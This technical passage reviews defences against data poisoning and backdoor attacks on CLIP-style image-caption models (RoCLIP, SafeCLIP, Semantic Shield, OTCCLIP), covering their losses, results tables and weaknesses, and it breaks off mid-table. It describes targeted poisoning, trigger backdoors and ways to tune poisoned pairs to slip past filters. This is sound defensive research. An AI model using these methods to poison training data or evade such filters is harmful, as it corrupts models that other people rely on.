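| Targeted | 512 per target | every 2nd epoch | 100% | 0% |
| Targeted | 5,000 per target | every 2nd epoch | 100% | 0% |
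| Targeted | 10,000 per target | every 2nd epoch | 100% | 12.5% |

In the first row, the number of mislabelled targets fell from 15 to 2 out of 16, far too large a difference to be due to chance. With $K = 2$, the same attack failed on all 16. The backdoor attack never succeeded in 300 attempts, so its true success rate on the tested model is probably below about 1%. Each result appears to come from a single training run, and other runs might differ.

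The last four rows correspond to poison rates of 0.01% to 1% for one target. If all 16 targets received 10,000 captions in the same run, the attacker planted 160,000 pairs, far more than the 1% of the dataset that the threat model allows. The researchers changed $K$ to 2 for these attacks, which reduced accuracy somewhat.

RoCLIP can hold against 5,000 planted captions despite having a little trouble against 50, partly because every planted pair also contains a copy of the target image. More poison therefore strengthens the pull towards the image's chosen caption as well as the pull towards trucks. An image planted 5,000 times gets 5,000 pulls towards trucks in an ordinary epoch and 5,000 towards its chosen caption in a matching epoch.

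The result is still hard to reconcile with the researchers' own test of similarity filtering. At a poison rate of 0.1%, many poisoned pairs in that test had higher similarities than almost all clean pairs after one ordinary epoch. The images in those pairs should then be matched with truck captions in the next matching epoch, making the attack worse. The altered images and captions may slow the attack enough in the first epochs to prevent this. The order of the epochs may also matter, since a matching epoch at the start would happen before the model learned anything from the false pairs.

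Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP again in 2024, with $K = 2$ and a poison rate of 0.05%. Targeted poisoning failed on CC1M and CC3M but succeeded for 37.5% of targets on Visual Genome.

The 2023 experiments also covered three other backdoors, using a smaller random sample of 100,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M. Each poison rate given here is for a single backdoor.

| Backdoor | Planted pairs | Poison rate | Success without defence | Success with RoCLIP |
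|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 90 | 0.09% | 28.0% | 0.33% |
| WaNet | 256 | 0.256% | 43.4% | 0.67% |
| Label-consistent | 512 | 0.512% | 97.3% | 0% |

Two of these attacks, Blended and WaNet, were fairly weak even without a defence. Blended succeeded on only 28% of test images, compared with nearly all of them in the tests of Bansal and colleagues. The table therefore gives less information about how well RoCLIP defends against strong versions of these two attacks.

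The altered images and captions are a more likely explanation for the impressive label-consistent result than matching is. A photo of a banana with a trigger already has a correct caption, and matching would replace it with another caption about bananas from the pool, so the model could still learn that the trigger means "banana". CleanCLIP's loss, which also trains on altered copies, had stopped the same kind of attack during pretraining.

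### How much the pool contributes

RoCLIP differs from ordinary training in two ways, the pool and the random alterations (augmentation). The CC1M results compare a model that has both with a model that has neither. To separate them, the researchers trained four models on 100,000 pairs for 30 epochs, with 15 targeted pairs and 90 pairs for a patch backdoor. Success rates were:

| Attack | Neither | Augmentation only | Pool only | Both |
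|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 75% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch backdoor | 42.3% | 0.33% | 0.67% | 0% |

Augmentation alone and the pool alone each removed most of the threat. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman conclude that augmentation helps but cannot fully defend the model. This is true of the targeted attack in this table, though the 12.5% may represent only one or two images. Against the backdoor, augmentation alone did better than the pool alone, apparently by one test image in 300.

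Augmentation probably works so well against this backdoor because the patch is small and always in the same corner. A random crop often cuts it off, and colour changes disrupt its pattern. Cropping also shifts the patch, and a fixed position works best for an attacker with so few planted pairs. A targeted attack similarly relies on repeating one image, which augmentation turns into many slightly different images.

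The experiment shows that the pool can stop a mild attack without augmentation. It is less clear how much the pool adds to augmentation, because augmentation alone left few successful attacks to prevent. The pool should help most against heavy attacks with thousands of captions per target, but the ablation used only 15 targeted pairs. Augmentation alone might also have stopped part of the main attack on CC1M.

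### Cats and dogs

The matching rule is probably weakest when the false label resembles the true one. A cat photo is far from truck captions but may be close to several dog captions even before any poisoning. If the attacker's label is "dog" and the nearest caption in the pool is about a dog, the matching epoch pulls the photo towards that label.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested this with 15 poisoned pairs drawn from eight pairs of categories: cat and dog, shark and goldfish, snake and alligator, bee and butterfly, deer and buffalo, soccer and basketball, hammer and screwdriver, and train and minivan. They report that RoCLIP was also effective against these attacks. They add that an attacker limited to similar categories has far fewer images and captions to choose from.

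The test addresses the right weakness but is mild. Several of the categories are not very alike. A train is easy to tell from a minivan, and goldfish captions probably have little in common with shark captions. Two breeds of terrier, which ImageNet treats as separate classes, would have been harder. The test also used fifteen poisoned pairs, the same number as the ablation, where augmentation alone had nearly stopped the targeted attack. RoCLIP could therefore pass this test even if similar categories often caused wrong matches.

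The researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one that takes the defence into account, but it adapts only the choice of categories. An attacker who knew about the pool could also choose a target image to suit it, such as a photo of a cat sitting on the bonnet of a truck. The nearest unpoisoned caption for that photo may well mention the truck, and if so, each matching epoch would help the attacker.

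## SafeCLIP trains images and texts apart and holds back suspicious pairs, 2024

RoCLIP trains on every poisoned pair in its ordinary epochs and relies on the matching epochs to undo the harm. Yang and colleagues designed SafeCLIP after finding that this leaves too little time. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a single ordinary epoch is enough to poison the model and make poisoned pairs inseparable from clean ones.

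They concluded that a defence has to filter out most poisoned pairs before normal training starts and keep them out until it ends. This is difficult without a trusted model, because a model can detect a false caption only if it has already learned roughly which images and captions belong together, and it can learn that only from the unchecked pairs. SafeCLIP therefore learns as much as it can from images and texts separately, then a very small amount from pairs. The model can then pick out a limited set of pairs that almost certainly match.

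### Five epochs without pairs

Training begins with a single-modality warm-up. For five epochs, SafeCLIP compares images only with images and captions only with captions, so a false caption has no effect on its image. Let $z_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $z_i^+$ the vector of a randomly altered copy. A queue $\mathcal{P}$ holds the vectors of recent images, and $\mathrm{NN}(z_i,\mathcal{P})$ is the one closest to $z_i$. For a batch of $N$ images, the loss is

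$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i,\mathcal{P}),\, z_i^{+}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(z_i,\mathcal{P}),\, z_k^{+}\rangle/\tau)}$$

The text encoder trains on captions with the same loss and its own queue. Both encoders use the nearest-neighbour method of Dwibedi and colleagues, which RoCLIP had also adapted. Unlike RoCLIP, SafeCLIP matches images with their nearest images and captions with their nearest captions.

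The warm-up groups similar images together and similar captions together. A cat photo with a false truck caption ends up among the other cat photos, and its caption among the other truck captions. To mislabel the photo, the attack then has to move its representation out of the cat group, which is harder than moving one that has not yet been grouped.

CleanCLIP's added loss would do much the same by comparing each image with an altered copy of itself. Yang and colleagues use neighbours from the queue instead because poisoned images, which share a photo or a trigger, can form a tight group away from their true category, and the neighbours are meant to draw them back. This may not work for targeted poisoning. If an attacker plants 500 copies of a photo in a million pairs, a queue that holds 2% of the images (the same share as RoCLIP's caption pool) would contain about ten of those copies, and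 the photo's nearest neighbour could be one of them.

### One slow pass over the pairs

After the warm-up, the images and the captions are each well organised, but nothing connects the two, so the similarity between an image and a caption means very little. SafeCLIP then makes one pass over all the pairs, including the poisoned ones, using the ordinary contrastive loss and a learning rate of 0.000005, a hundredth of the normal 0.0005.

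Clean pairs gain more from this pass than poisoned ones because training on one clean pair also helps similar pairs. Suppose that one caption in 500 is about a cat, so a million pairs include 2,000 clean cat pairs. The warm-up has placed the cat photos close together, so each of these pairs moves every cat photo a little towards cat captions, including the photo with the false captions. If the attacker has planted 500 truck captions for that photo, they pull it towards truck captions, but the 2,000 clean pairs outweigh them. If the attacker planted 5,000, they would outnumber the clean cat pairs, and the separation should then start to fail.

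### Dividing the data

SafeCLIP now computes the similarity $s_i$ of each image to its own caption and fits a Gaussian mixture with two components. In other words, it describes the similarities as two overlapping bell curves, one with a higher average than the other. For each pair it then calculates

$$p_i = \frac{\pi_h\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_h,\sigma_h^2)}{\pi_h\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_h,\sigma_h^2)+\pi_l\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_l,\sigma_l^2)}$$

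where $\pi$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the share of pairs, the average and the standard deviation of the higher curve ($h$) and the lower curve ($l$). Pairs with $p_i$ above 0.9 form the safe set, and all other pairs form the risky set.

$p_i$ is the probability that a pair belongs to the better-matched group, but the algorithm uses it as the probability that the pair is clean. More than 99% of the pairs in CC1M were clean, yet 11.4% passed the threshold. The worse-matched group must therefore consist mostly of clean pairs whose captions describe their images loosely.

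### Training on both sets

From here on, SafeCLIP trains on the safe set as pairs and on the risky set as separate images and captions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeCLIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{risky}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})$$

SafeCLIP also randomly alters the images and captions in the safe set, as RoCLIP does. At the end of each epoch, it ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset. Pairs can also leave the safe set, so a poisoned pair that gets in may be removed an epoch later.

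The main experiments ran for 48 epochs, by the end of which the safe set should contain a little over half of CC1M. The model never learns which captions go with which images from the remaining pairs, except during the one slow pass or if they were in the safe set earlier. Growing the safe set slowly is important for safety. In an earlier draft of the paper, Yang and colleagues tested growth of 5% per epoch on 100,000 pairs, with 30 false captions for each of 16 target images. The attack success rate rose by 37.5 percentage points, or six of the 16 targets. If the safe set starts at 15%, as the draft suggests, growth of 5% per epoch would bring in the whole dataset, including every poisoned pair, after 17 epochs.

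SafeCLIP seems to tolerate longer training better than RoCLIP. In a 64-epoch run on CC1M, the safe set reached 80% of the data, and neither targeted poisoning nor a patch backdoor succeeded.

### A clean pair and a poisoned pair

The table shows these steps for two pairs, using invented similarities. It assumes that similarities are distributed around a mean of 0.10 for 80% of pairs and 0.25 for the other 20%, both with a standard deviation of 0.05.

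| Stage | Kitten photo with "a kitten in a basket" | Cat photo with "a red truck parked at the kerb" |
|---|---|---|
| After five single-modality epochs | photo near cat photos, caption near cat captions; similarity 0.02 | photo near cat photos, caption near truck captions; similarity 0.01 |
| After the slow pass | similarity 0.30 | similarity 0.05 |
| Value of $p_i$ | 0.998 | 0.0001 |
| Set | safe | risky |
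| Effect of the next epoch | moves the photo towards its caption | moves the photo towards a similar photo, and the caption towards a similar caption |

With these curves, a pair needs a similarity of about 0.235 to enter the safe set. A clean beach photo with a similarity of 0.20 to its caption has a $p_i$ of only 0.53, so it starts in the risky set with the poisoned pairs. As the safe set grows, the beach photo will probably enter it within a few epochs. Meanwhile, the cat photo moves further into the cat group, so its similarity to the truck caption should stay among the lowest in the dataset.

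### Results on four datasets

Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP with the same settings on the four usual training sets. They used a poison rate of 0.05% for targeted poisoning and the BadNet patch, and 0.15% for the other backdoors, which failed at lower rates even against an undefended model.

The 0.05% for targeted poisoning probably counts one target, since the earlier draft describes 500 captions per target in CC1M as a rate of 0.05%. With 16 targets, the attacker would then have planted 8,000 pairs in CC1M, or 0.8% of the data. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

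| Training set | Defence | Targeted | BadNet | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1M | none | 93.75 | 100 | 71.0 | 99.3 | 96.3 |
| CC1M | SafeCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CC3M | none | 93.75 | 100 | 58.3 | 100 | 96 |
| CC3M | SafeCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| MSCOCO | none | 62.5 | 31.0 | 71.6 | 95.3 | 7.6 |
| MSCOCO | SafeCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Visual Genome | none | 62.5 | 1.3 | 28.6 | 90.3 | 18.6 |
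| Visual Genome | SafeCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The results on CC1M and CC3M are strong evidence that SafeCLIP works because most of the attacks succeeded almost every time without a defence. Some of the results on the smaller datasets provide little evidence because, even without a defence, the patch attack hardly worked on Visual Genome and WaNet hardly worked on MSCOCO. SafeCLIP also stopped targeted poisoning and the patch attack when the image encoder was a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50.

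RoCLIP did just as well as SafeCLIP on CC1M and CC3M in the same tests, and almost as well on MSCOCO. It was clearly worse only on Visual Genome, where targeted poisoning succeeded for 37.5% of targets and the Blended attack succeeded on 9.6% of test images. SafeCLIP's main advantage in this paper is therefore accuracy, which stayed about level with ordinary training while RoCLIP's fell by nearly ten points.

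The comparison with RoCLIP also depends heavily on the settings. In the earlier draft, targeted poisoning of a million-pair dataset succeeded against RoCLIP for 15 of 16 targets, using 100 poisoned captions per target. The published version ran RoCLIP with matching in every second epoch and stopped after 24 epochs, as RoCLIP's inventors recommend for heavy attacks. These settings probably explain why the results changed.

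SafeCLIP's results were less consistent in an independent test. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained on the 2.3 million pairs of CC3M that they could still download. Their patch attack never succeeded against SafeCLIP, but the Blended attack succeeded on 53.6% of test images at a poison rate of 0.1%, lower than the rate Yang and colleagues had used.

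Huang and colleagues also measured how often SafeCLIP's filter rates a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The filter reached 83.4% for the patch, 85.8% for WaNet and 81.7% for targeted poisoning, but only 57.0% for Blended and 46.9% for the label-consistent attack.

SafeCLIP does not need a perfect ranking, because a poisoned pair in the middle of the list stays out of the safe set for a long time. But a filter that is close to guessing admits poisoned pairs almost as often as clean ones. Near-random performance is expected on the label-consistent attack, because its captions correctly describe the images. It is harder to explain on Blended, since the filter scored 82.2% on another pattern that covers the whole image.

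### What each part contributes

Yang and colleagues varied the warm-up and counted how many poisoned pairs were in the safe set when it first formed. The last column converts their percentages into pairs, assuming they used CC1M with 8,000 poisoned pairs.

| Single-modality epochs | Slow passes over the pairs | Poisoned pairs that enter the safe set | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.09% | 7 |
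| 1 | 1 | 1% | 80 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03% | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 12.28% | 980 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8% | 540 |

These figures support the view that the poison rate is for one target, because if CC1M contained only 500 poisoned pairs, 0.09% of them would be less than half a pair.

One single-modality epoch gives most of the benefit, and going from five to ten makes little difference. The slow pass is essential. Without it, 12.28% of the poisoned pairs enter the safe set, which is about what a random draw would give, since the safe set normally contains 11.4% of CC1M. The earlier draft shows the same pattern, with 27.5% of the poisoned pairs among the top 30% of all pairs. The model's image and caption embeddings are unrelated until it has trained on some pairs, so their similarity can't be used to separate true captions from false ones.

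The figure for a second slow pass is less reliable. More training on poisoned pairs would plausibly let more of them through, but 6.8% is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's tests. Yang and colleagues tried a single pass at ten times the usual slow learning rate, which should change the model more than two passes at the usual one, and targeted poisoning still failed on CC1M, MSCOCO and Visual Genome. The earlier draft also gives exactly 6.8% for two passes, but as the share of poisoned pairs found in the top 30% of the data. Every other figure in the table changed between the two versions, so this one may be left over from the draft.

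Two further tests removed parts of the method and measured the success of targeted poisoning at the end of training:

| Version | CC1M | MSCOCO | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No single-modality loss on the risky set | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| No nearest neighbours | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |

With 16 targets, 12.5% is two images and 25% is four. Both changes let attacks succeed on all three datasets, which is less likely to be chance than two images on one dataset would be. The loss on the risky set probably helps by keeping poisoned images in their true groups while the rest of the model changes. Without it, the cat photo's similarity to a truck caption may gradually rise until the pair enters the safe set.

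The nearest neighbours evidently help, despite the doubt about copies in the queue. According to the earlier draft, they made little difference to the filter with 100 poisoned captions per target, but with 500 they reduced the share of poisoned pairs in the top 30% by 7.3 percentage points.

The draft also includes a test that shows why SafeCLIP withholds the contrastive loss from risky pairs. On a million pairs with 500 false captions per target, 15 of 16 attacks succeeded without a defence. The same number succeeded against CleanCLIP's method, which applies that loss to every pair, but only one succeeded against SafeCLIP.

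### How strict the threshold should be

A lower threshold gives the model more pairs to learn from at the start, but it also lets in more poison. The paper gives the amount of poison in the safe set as a rate, apparently for one target. Converted into pairs for all 16 targets, the results on CC1M are:

| Threshold for $p_i$ | Share of the data in the safe set | Poisoned pairs in the safe set, out of 8,000 |
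|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.8% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11.4% | about 7 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | about 145 |
| 0.5 | 45.2% | about 450 |

The seven pairs at the default threshold match the warm-up test, which suggests that this reading of the rates is right. Even at 0.5, the filter excludes about 94% of the poison. But 450 pairs still average 28 false captions per target, and Carlini and Terzis had succeeded with three in a larger dataset.

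Raising the threshold to 0.95 excludes all the poison but leaves too little data to train on. The safe set shrinks to half its size on CC1M, to 0.7% of MSCOCO, and to almost nothing on Visual Genome. Yang and colleagues chose 0.9 for every dataset.

SafeCLIP eventually trains on as many pairs as the threshold of 0.5 would admit, but by then the model is better at recognising false captions. In the draft's example, poisoned pairs made up 0.08% of the whole dataset. Just after the warm-up, they made up 0.018% of the safe set, which is the data that SafeCLIP trains on as pairs. Their share of the safe set then fell towards zero even as the set grew.

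### Attackers who know about SafeCLIP

Yang and colleagues also considered attacks that take the defence into account, including one that targets the single-modality loss. The attacker adds a trigger to images of the target category and keeps their captions accurate, hoping that the image encoder will learn to associate the trigger with that category. A linear probe would then mislabel any image that contains the trigger.

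In a test on CC1M with up to 1,500 such images (0.15%), the warm-up sent 94.5% of them to the risky set, and the attack never succeeded against a linear probe. But the risky set contains 88.6% of all pairs, so the filtering may not explain why the attack failed. The random alterations may have disrupted the trigger, or the attack may have been too weak to succeed even without a defense. The paper doesn't report the same attack's success rate on an undefended model, which would help to decide between these explanations.

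The other attack comes from semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The attacker plants a series of images that gradually blend a photo of the target category into the photo to be mislabelled. Yang and colleagues argue that this cannot do more harm than ordinary targeted poisoning, because the blended images need captions about the target category to affect a CLIP-style model. Those captions are harmless on the images closest to that category and plainly false on the others. The argument is reasonable, but they report no experiment to test it.

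Neither attack is designed to evade the filter. The method is public, so an attacker could run the warm-up on a public dataset such as CC3M, score thousands of candidate pairs and plant only those that look safe. Choosing captions more carefully does help attackers. With captions from *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), targeted poisoning succeeded against SafeCLIP about 64% of the time on CC3M data, compared with 25% for a simpler method.

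Yang and colleagues also tested several triggers at once on MSCOCO. In one version, every poisoned image carried the BadNet, WaNet and Blended triggers together. In two others, each trigger had its own set of images, and the three triggers either shared one target label or had different ones. SafeCLIP reduced the attack success rate to 0% in every version.

These attacks were probably very weak. The total poison rate was 0.05%, or 40 images, except in the version with three labels, where each trigger had its own 0.05%. If the triggers shared the 40 images equally, each had about 13. The researchers had used 0.15% for WaNet and Blended in the main experiments because lower rates did not work. When Huang and colleagues combined three triggers at a poison rate of 0.1% on CC3M, the attack succeeded against SafeCLIP on about a third of test images, whether the triggers shared one target label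 or had several.

### Higher poison rates

Doubling the poison rate to 0.1% made little difference. A patch backdoor still failed on both MSCOCO and CC1M. Targeted poisoning failed on MSCOCO and succeeded for one of 16 targets on CC1M. At 0.5%, the paper reports only a patch backdoor on MSCOCO, which again had a 0% success rate.

In the appendix, however, Yang and colleagues write that at a poisoning rate of 0.5% they could not separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones after the warm-up. They don't say which attack or dataset they mean. It may be targeted poisoning, for which they give no results at this rate, or CC1M, where the entry for the patch at 0.5% is blank. Such a limit is to be expected for targeted poisoning, because 0.5% of a million pairs would give one target 5,000 false captions, probably more than there are clean pairs in the photo's own category.

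The appendix and the MSCOCO result could even describe the same run, because an attack can fail after poisoned pairs have passed the filter. SafeCLIP also crops and recolours the images it trains on together with their captions, and such changes alone nearly stopped a patch backdoor in the RoCLIP experiments. The patch was fairly weak on MSCOCO anyway, succeeding on only 31% of test images at a poisoning rate of 0.05% without a defence. The 0% is therefore good evidence that SafeCLIP stops a small patch at this rate on MSCOCO, but it does little to show that the filter still works.

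Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) retested SafeCLIP on MSCOCO in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, and their results fit this explanation. The patch attack succeeded on 0.33% of test images and the Blended attack on 36.67%. Targeted poisoning succeeded for 25% of targets. Cropping removes a patch more easily than Blended's pattern, which covers the whole image.

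It is unclear how much poison they used. Their paper gives a rate of 0.05% for targeted poisoning in one sentence, but elsewhere gives 0.5% for targeted poisoning and 5% for backdoors. Without a defence, their backdoor patch succeeded on 31.0% of images. Yang and colleagues reported the same figure with 0.05% poison, which would be a strange coincidence if the rate here were 5%.

Zhang and colleagues add that, at a poison rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP puts more than 70% of the clean data in the risky set. On CC1M, the risky set starts with nearly 89% of the data even at a rate of 0.05%, so a large risky set alone does not show that the filter has failed. The poison that enters the safe set is a more serious problem at high rates. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small collection of verified pairs would let SafeCLIP withstand much more poison, but it would then depend on the kind of checked data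 that pretraining defences try to avoid.

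## Comparing image regions with words, 2024 to 2025

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both judge whether an image and a caption belong together by the similarity between one vector for the whole image and one for the whole caption. Each vector mostly reflects the main subject, so a caption can score well even if one of its words fits nothing in the picture. Zhang and colleagues presented their own defence, OTCCLIP, in September 2025 and argued that the whole-image vectors in RoCLIP and SafeCLIP lose the small inconsistencies that could reveal a poisoned pair.

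A year earlier, Ishmam and Thomas (2024) had also proposed a defence based on the parts of an image, in *Semantic Shield*. They worried that contrastive training lets a model base an image's vector on any region, including a trigger unrelated to the caption.

### Semantic Shield

Semantic Shield uses a language model to list visual features that a caption's subject should have, then checks whether the image contains them. For a caption about a dog digging in the dirt, the language model Vicuna listed a sharp paw, a long tail, a fur coat, and sharp nails and teeth. Ishmam and Thomas call these features knowledge elements. Vicuna produces 25 of them from the text alone, and the method keeps the five most similar to the image. If an attacker gives a cat photo a caption about a truck, the elements will be things like wheels and headlights, which no part of the photo should match well.

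The image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares called patches. Its attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the image's vector. Let $x_{i,p}$ be the vector of patch $p$ in image $i$, and $e_q^c$ the vector of element $q$ for caption $c$. The match between image and caption is, in essence,

$$\omega_i^c = \max_q \sum_p \langle x_{i,p}, e_q^c\rangle$$

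The researchers tried three ways of using this score. An alignment loss raises the score for an image's own caption and lowers it for other captions. An attention loss penalises the model for attending to patches that fit the elements badly. A weight on each image-caption pair makes poorly matched pairs count less in the contrastive loss. The final version uses only the attention loss and the weights, because adding the alignment loss made the defence slightly worse.

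They argue that a backdoor trigger can't become associated with any element because it covers a paw in one image and teeth in another. But every poisoned pair combines the trigger with elements of the attacker's target, so the alignment loss could teach the model that association. Their results suggest that it does, since with the alignment loss alone, the WaNet backdoor still put a target caption among the first ten search results for 88% of test images. Adding the attention loss reduced this to 7%, and adding the weights as well reduced it to zero.

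As printed, the formula for the weights uses an image's best score over all the captions in the batch, so the mislabelled cat photo would keep a high weight whenever another caption mentioned a cat. The paper's explanation only makes sense if the weight depends on the pair's own caption, so the formula may be a misprint.

### Search results with Semantic Shield

Ishmam and Thomas trained on MSCOCO and on Flickr30k, a set of about 32,000 photos with five captions each. They tested search rather than classification, counting how often an attacked image retrieved a caption about the target category. The backdoor attacks poisoned 0.01% of the training data. One of them, BPP, hides its trigger in a slight reduction of the image's colour levels.

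Two further attacks targeted whole categories instead of single images. One paired dog photos with captions about boats, at a poisoning rate of 0.24% on MSCOCO, and was tested on dog photos the model had not seen. The other also paired train photos with captions about zebras, for a total poisoning rate of 0.52%.

In the supplement to *Semantic Shield* (2024), they added a comparison with RoCLIP. Its code was not yet public, so they wrote their own version. The table gives the percentage of attacked images on MSCOCO with a target caption among the first ten results:

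| Defence | Patch | BPP | WaNet | Dogs to boats | Trains to zebras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 100 | 100 | 82.0 | 98.0 |
| CleanCLIP's loss | 17.9 | 55.2 | 23.7 | 5.7 | 89.2 |
| RoCLIP | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 7.7 | 17.7 |
| Semantic Shield | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

RoCLIP stopped the backdoors on MSCOCO about as well as Semantic Shield, but it reduced the accuracy of ordinary search much more. In the models attacked with the patch, the right image was among the first ten results for 59% of captions with RoCLIP, 74% with Semantic Shield and 75% without a defence.

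Some of the paper's other figures cannot be right. For example, it reports that one baseline on Flickr30k returns a target caption as the top result for 4.67% of images but among the top five for only 2.21%. Semantic Shield's rates are low enough throughout that errors of this size would not change the conclusion.

It is less clear whether the method would work for pretraining on web data. The image encoder had already been trained on ImageNet, so it could tell a dog from a boat before it saw any poison. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP were designed to work without that earlier training. On MSCOCO, the elements also came from the dataset's 80 object categories, which web data doesn't have. On Flickr30k, they came from the captions alone, and none of the three backdoors succeeded on any test image.

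The researchers did not test a label-consistent attack, which could be harder to stop because the elements really are in the picture. They expect the method to work less well on charts and abstract text, and they note that an attacker could use a caption to attack the language model itself.

Creating the elements takes little time at this scale. It took 30 minutes for Flickr30k with Mistral, another small language model, and the defence worked about as well as with Vicuna.

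### Images and captions as two distributions

OTCCLIP keeps RoCLIP's basic idea of giving each image the best-matching caption from a changing pool, but it compares images and captions in more detail. It does not need a language model or a trained image encoder.

An image encoder computes a vector for each region of an image before it produces a single vector for the whole image. For a ResNet-50 and images of the usual size, the regions form a 7 by 7 grid. The text encoder also computes a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. OTCCLIP compares these two sets of vectors using optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the most efficient way to move material from one set of places to another.

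Suppose an image has $n$ patches and a caption has $m$ tokens. Each patch holds $1/n$ of the material, and each token must receive $1/m$. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity of patch $u$ to token $v$, moving one unit between them costs $C_{uv} = 1 - S_{uv}$. A transport plan $T$ specifies how much goes from each patch to each token. The cheapest plan solves

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_v T_{uv}=\frac1n,\quad \sum_u T_{uv}=\frac1m$$

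A low total cost means that the patches and tokens can be matched well. The constraints require every word to receive its full share from somewhere in the image, so a caption cannot score well on one good word alone.

Solving this problem exactly is slow, and OTCCLIP has to solve it for every image and every caption in the pool. It therefore uses a faster approximation from Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, which favours plans that spread the material out:

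$$T^{\varepsilon} = \arg\min_T\ \sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv} - \varepsilon H(T),\qquad H(T) = -\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\log T_{uv}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the plan, which is highest when the material is spread evenly, and $\varepsilon$ sets the weight given to entropy. The solution always has the form $T_{uv} = a_u\,e^{-C_{uv}/\varepsilon}\,b_v$. The algorithm finds it by starting from the table of values $e^{-C_{uv}/\varepsilon}$, rescaling each row to its required total, then each column, and repeating until both match. These steps run well on graphics processors, and OTCCLIP does 100 rounds of them.

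Zhang and colleagues write the entropy term with a plus sign, which would favour concentrated plans. Their algorithm is standard, so the sign is probably a notation error.

### Two patches and two words

In this example, a photo of a cat on a sofa has one patch for the cat and one for the sofa. The true caption is "a cat on a sofa", and an attacker's caption is "a truck carrying a sofa". For simplicity, only the two nouns in each caption count. The similarities are invented, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

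| | True caption: "cat" | True caption: "sofa" | False caption: "truck" | False caption: "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to cat patch | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Similarity to sofa patch | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Share moved from cat patch | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Share moved from sofa patch | 0.024 | 0.476 | 0.189 | 0.311 |

If the image vector is the average of its patch vectors and the caption vector is the average of its word vectors, their inner product, before the final scaling to magnitude 1, is the average of the four patch-word similarities. That average is 0.40 for both captions, so it doesn't distinguish them.

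Optimal transport can tell the two captions apart. For the true caption, nearly all the material moves at a cost of 0.30, and the total cost is 0.33. For the false one, the first rescaling of the rows sends only 0.13 of the material to "truck" and 0.87 to "sofa". The column step must then raise the share of "truck" to 0.5, even though neither patch resembles a truck. The final plan has a total cost of 0.59, so OTCCLIP would choose the true caption.

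The false caption here fits half of the photo. If an attacker instead captions a photo of a lone cat "a red truck parked at the kerb", the whole caption is wrong, and comparing whole-image vectors should also reveal the mismatch. Comparing regions with words should therefore help most with captions that are partly right.

### From matching to training

The caption pool works as it does in RoCLIP and holds 10,000 captions. Matching a million images against the pool requires solving ten billion transport problems in each matching epoch. Targeted poisoning always failed in tests with pools of 1,024, 2,048 and 10,000 captions.

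After matching, OTCCLIP trains on the new pairs with the contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_c$, which still uses whole-image and whole-caption vectors. It then adds two losses based on transport. Let $M(A,B)$ be the transport cost between two sets of vectors, $F_j$ the patches of image $j$, and $Y_j$ the tokens of its matched caption:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IM}}=\sum_j M(F_j,Y_j),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}}=\sum_j \big[M(F_j,F_j)+M(Y_j,Y_j)\big]$$

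$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_c+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IM}}+0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IM}}$ pulls each patch towards the words that the plan assigns to it. If the matched caption is only partly right, the words that fit the image pull mainly on the patches they describe. But words that don't fit any patch still pull on some of them, because the plan has to assign every word its full share of weight.

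$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}}$ compares an image with itself and a caption with itself. Zhang and colleagues use it to preserve differences within an image, such as those between the several tyres of a car. The loss has an effect only because the entropy term forces the plan to move some material between different patches. Without that term, the plan could leave every patch where it is, and the loss would be zero if each patch had a similarity of 1 to itself.

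As in RoCLIP, matching happens every second epoch. The pseudocode for the other epochs leaves out both the matching step and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}}$, so the model apparently trains on the original pairs. In those epochs, both remaining losses would then pull an image toward its false caption.

### Retesting the older defences

Zhang and colleagues compared OTCCLIP with ordinary training, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on three datasets. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

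| Training set | Defence | Targeted | BadNet | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1M | none | 93.75 | 93.25 | 71.0 | 99.3 | 97.42 |
| CC1M | RoCLIP | 56.25 | 11.72 | 5.31 | 23.71 | 26.27 |
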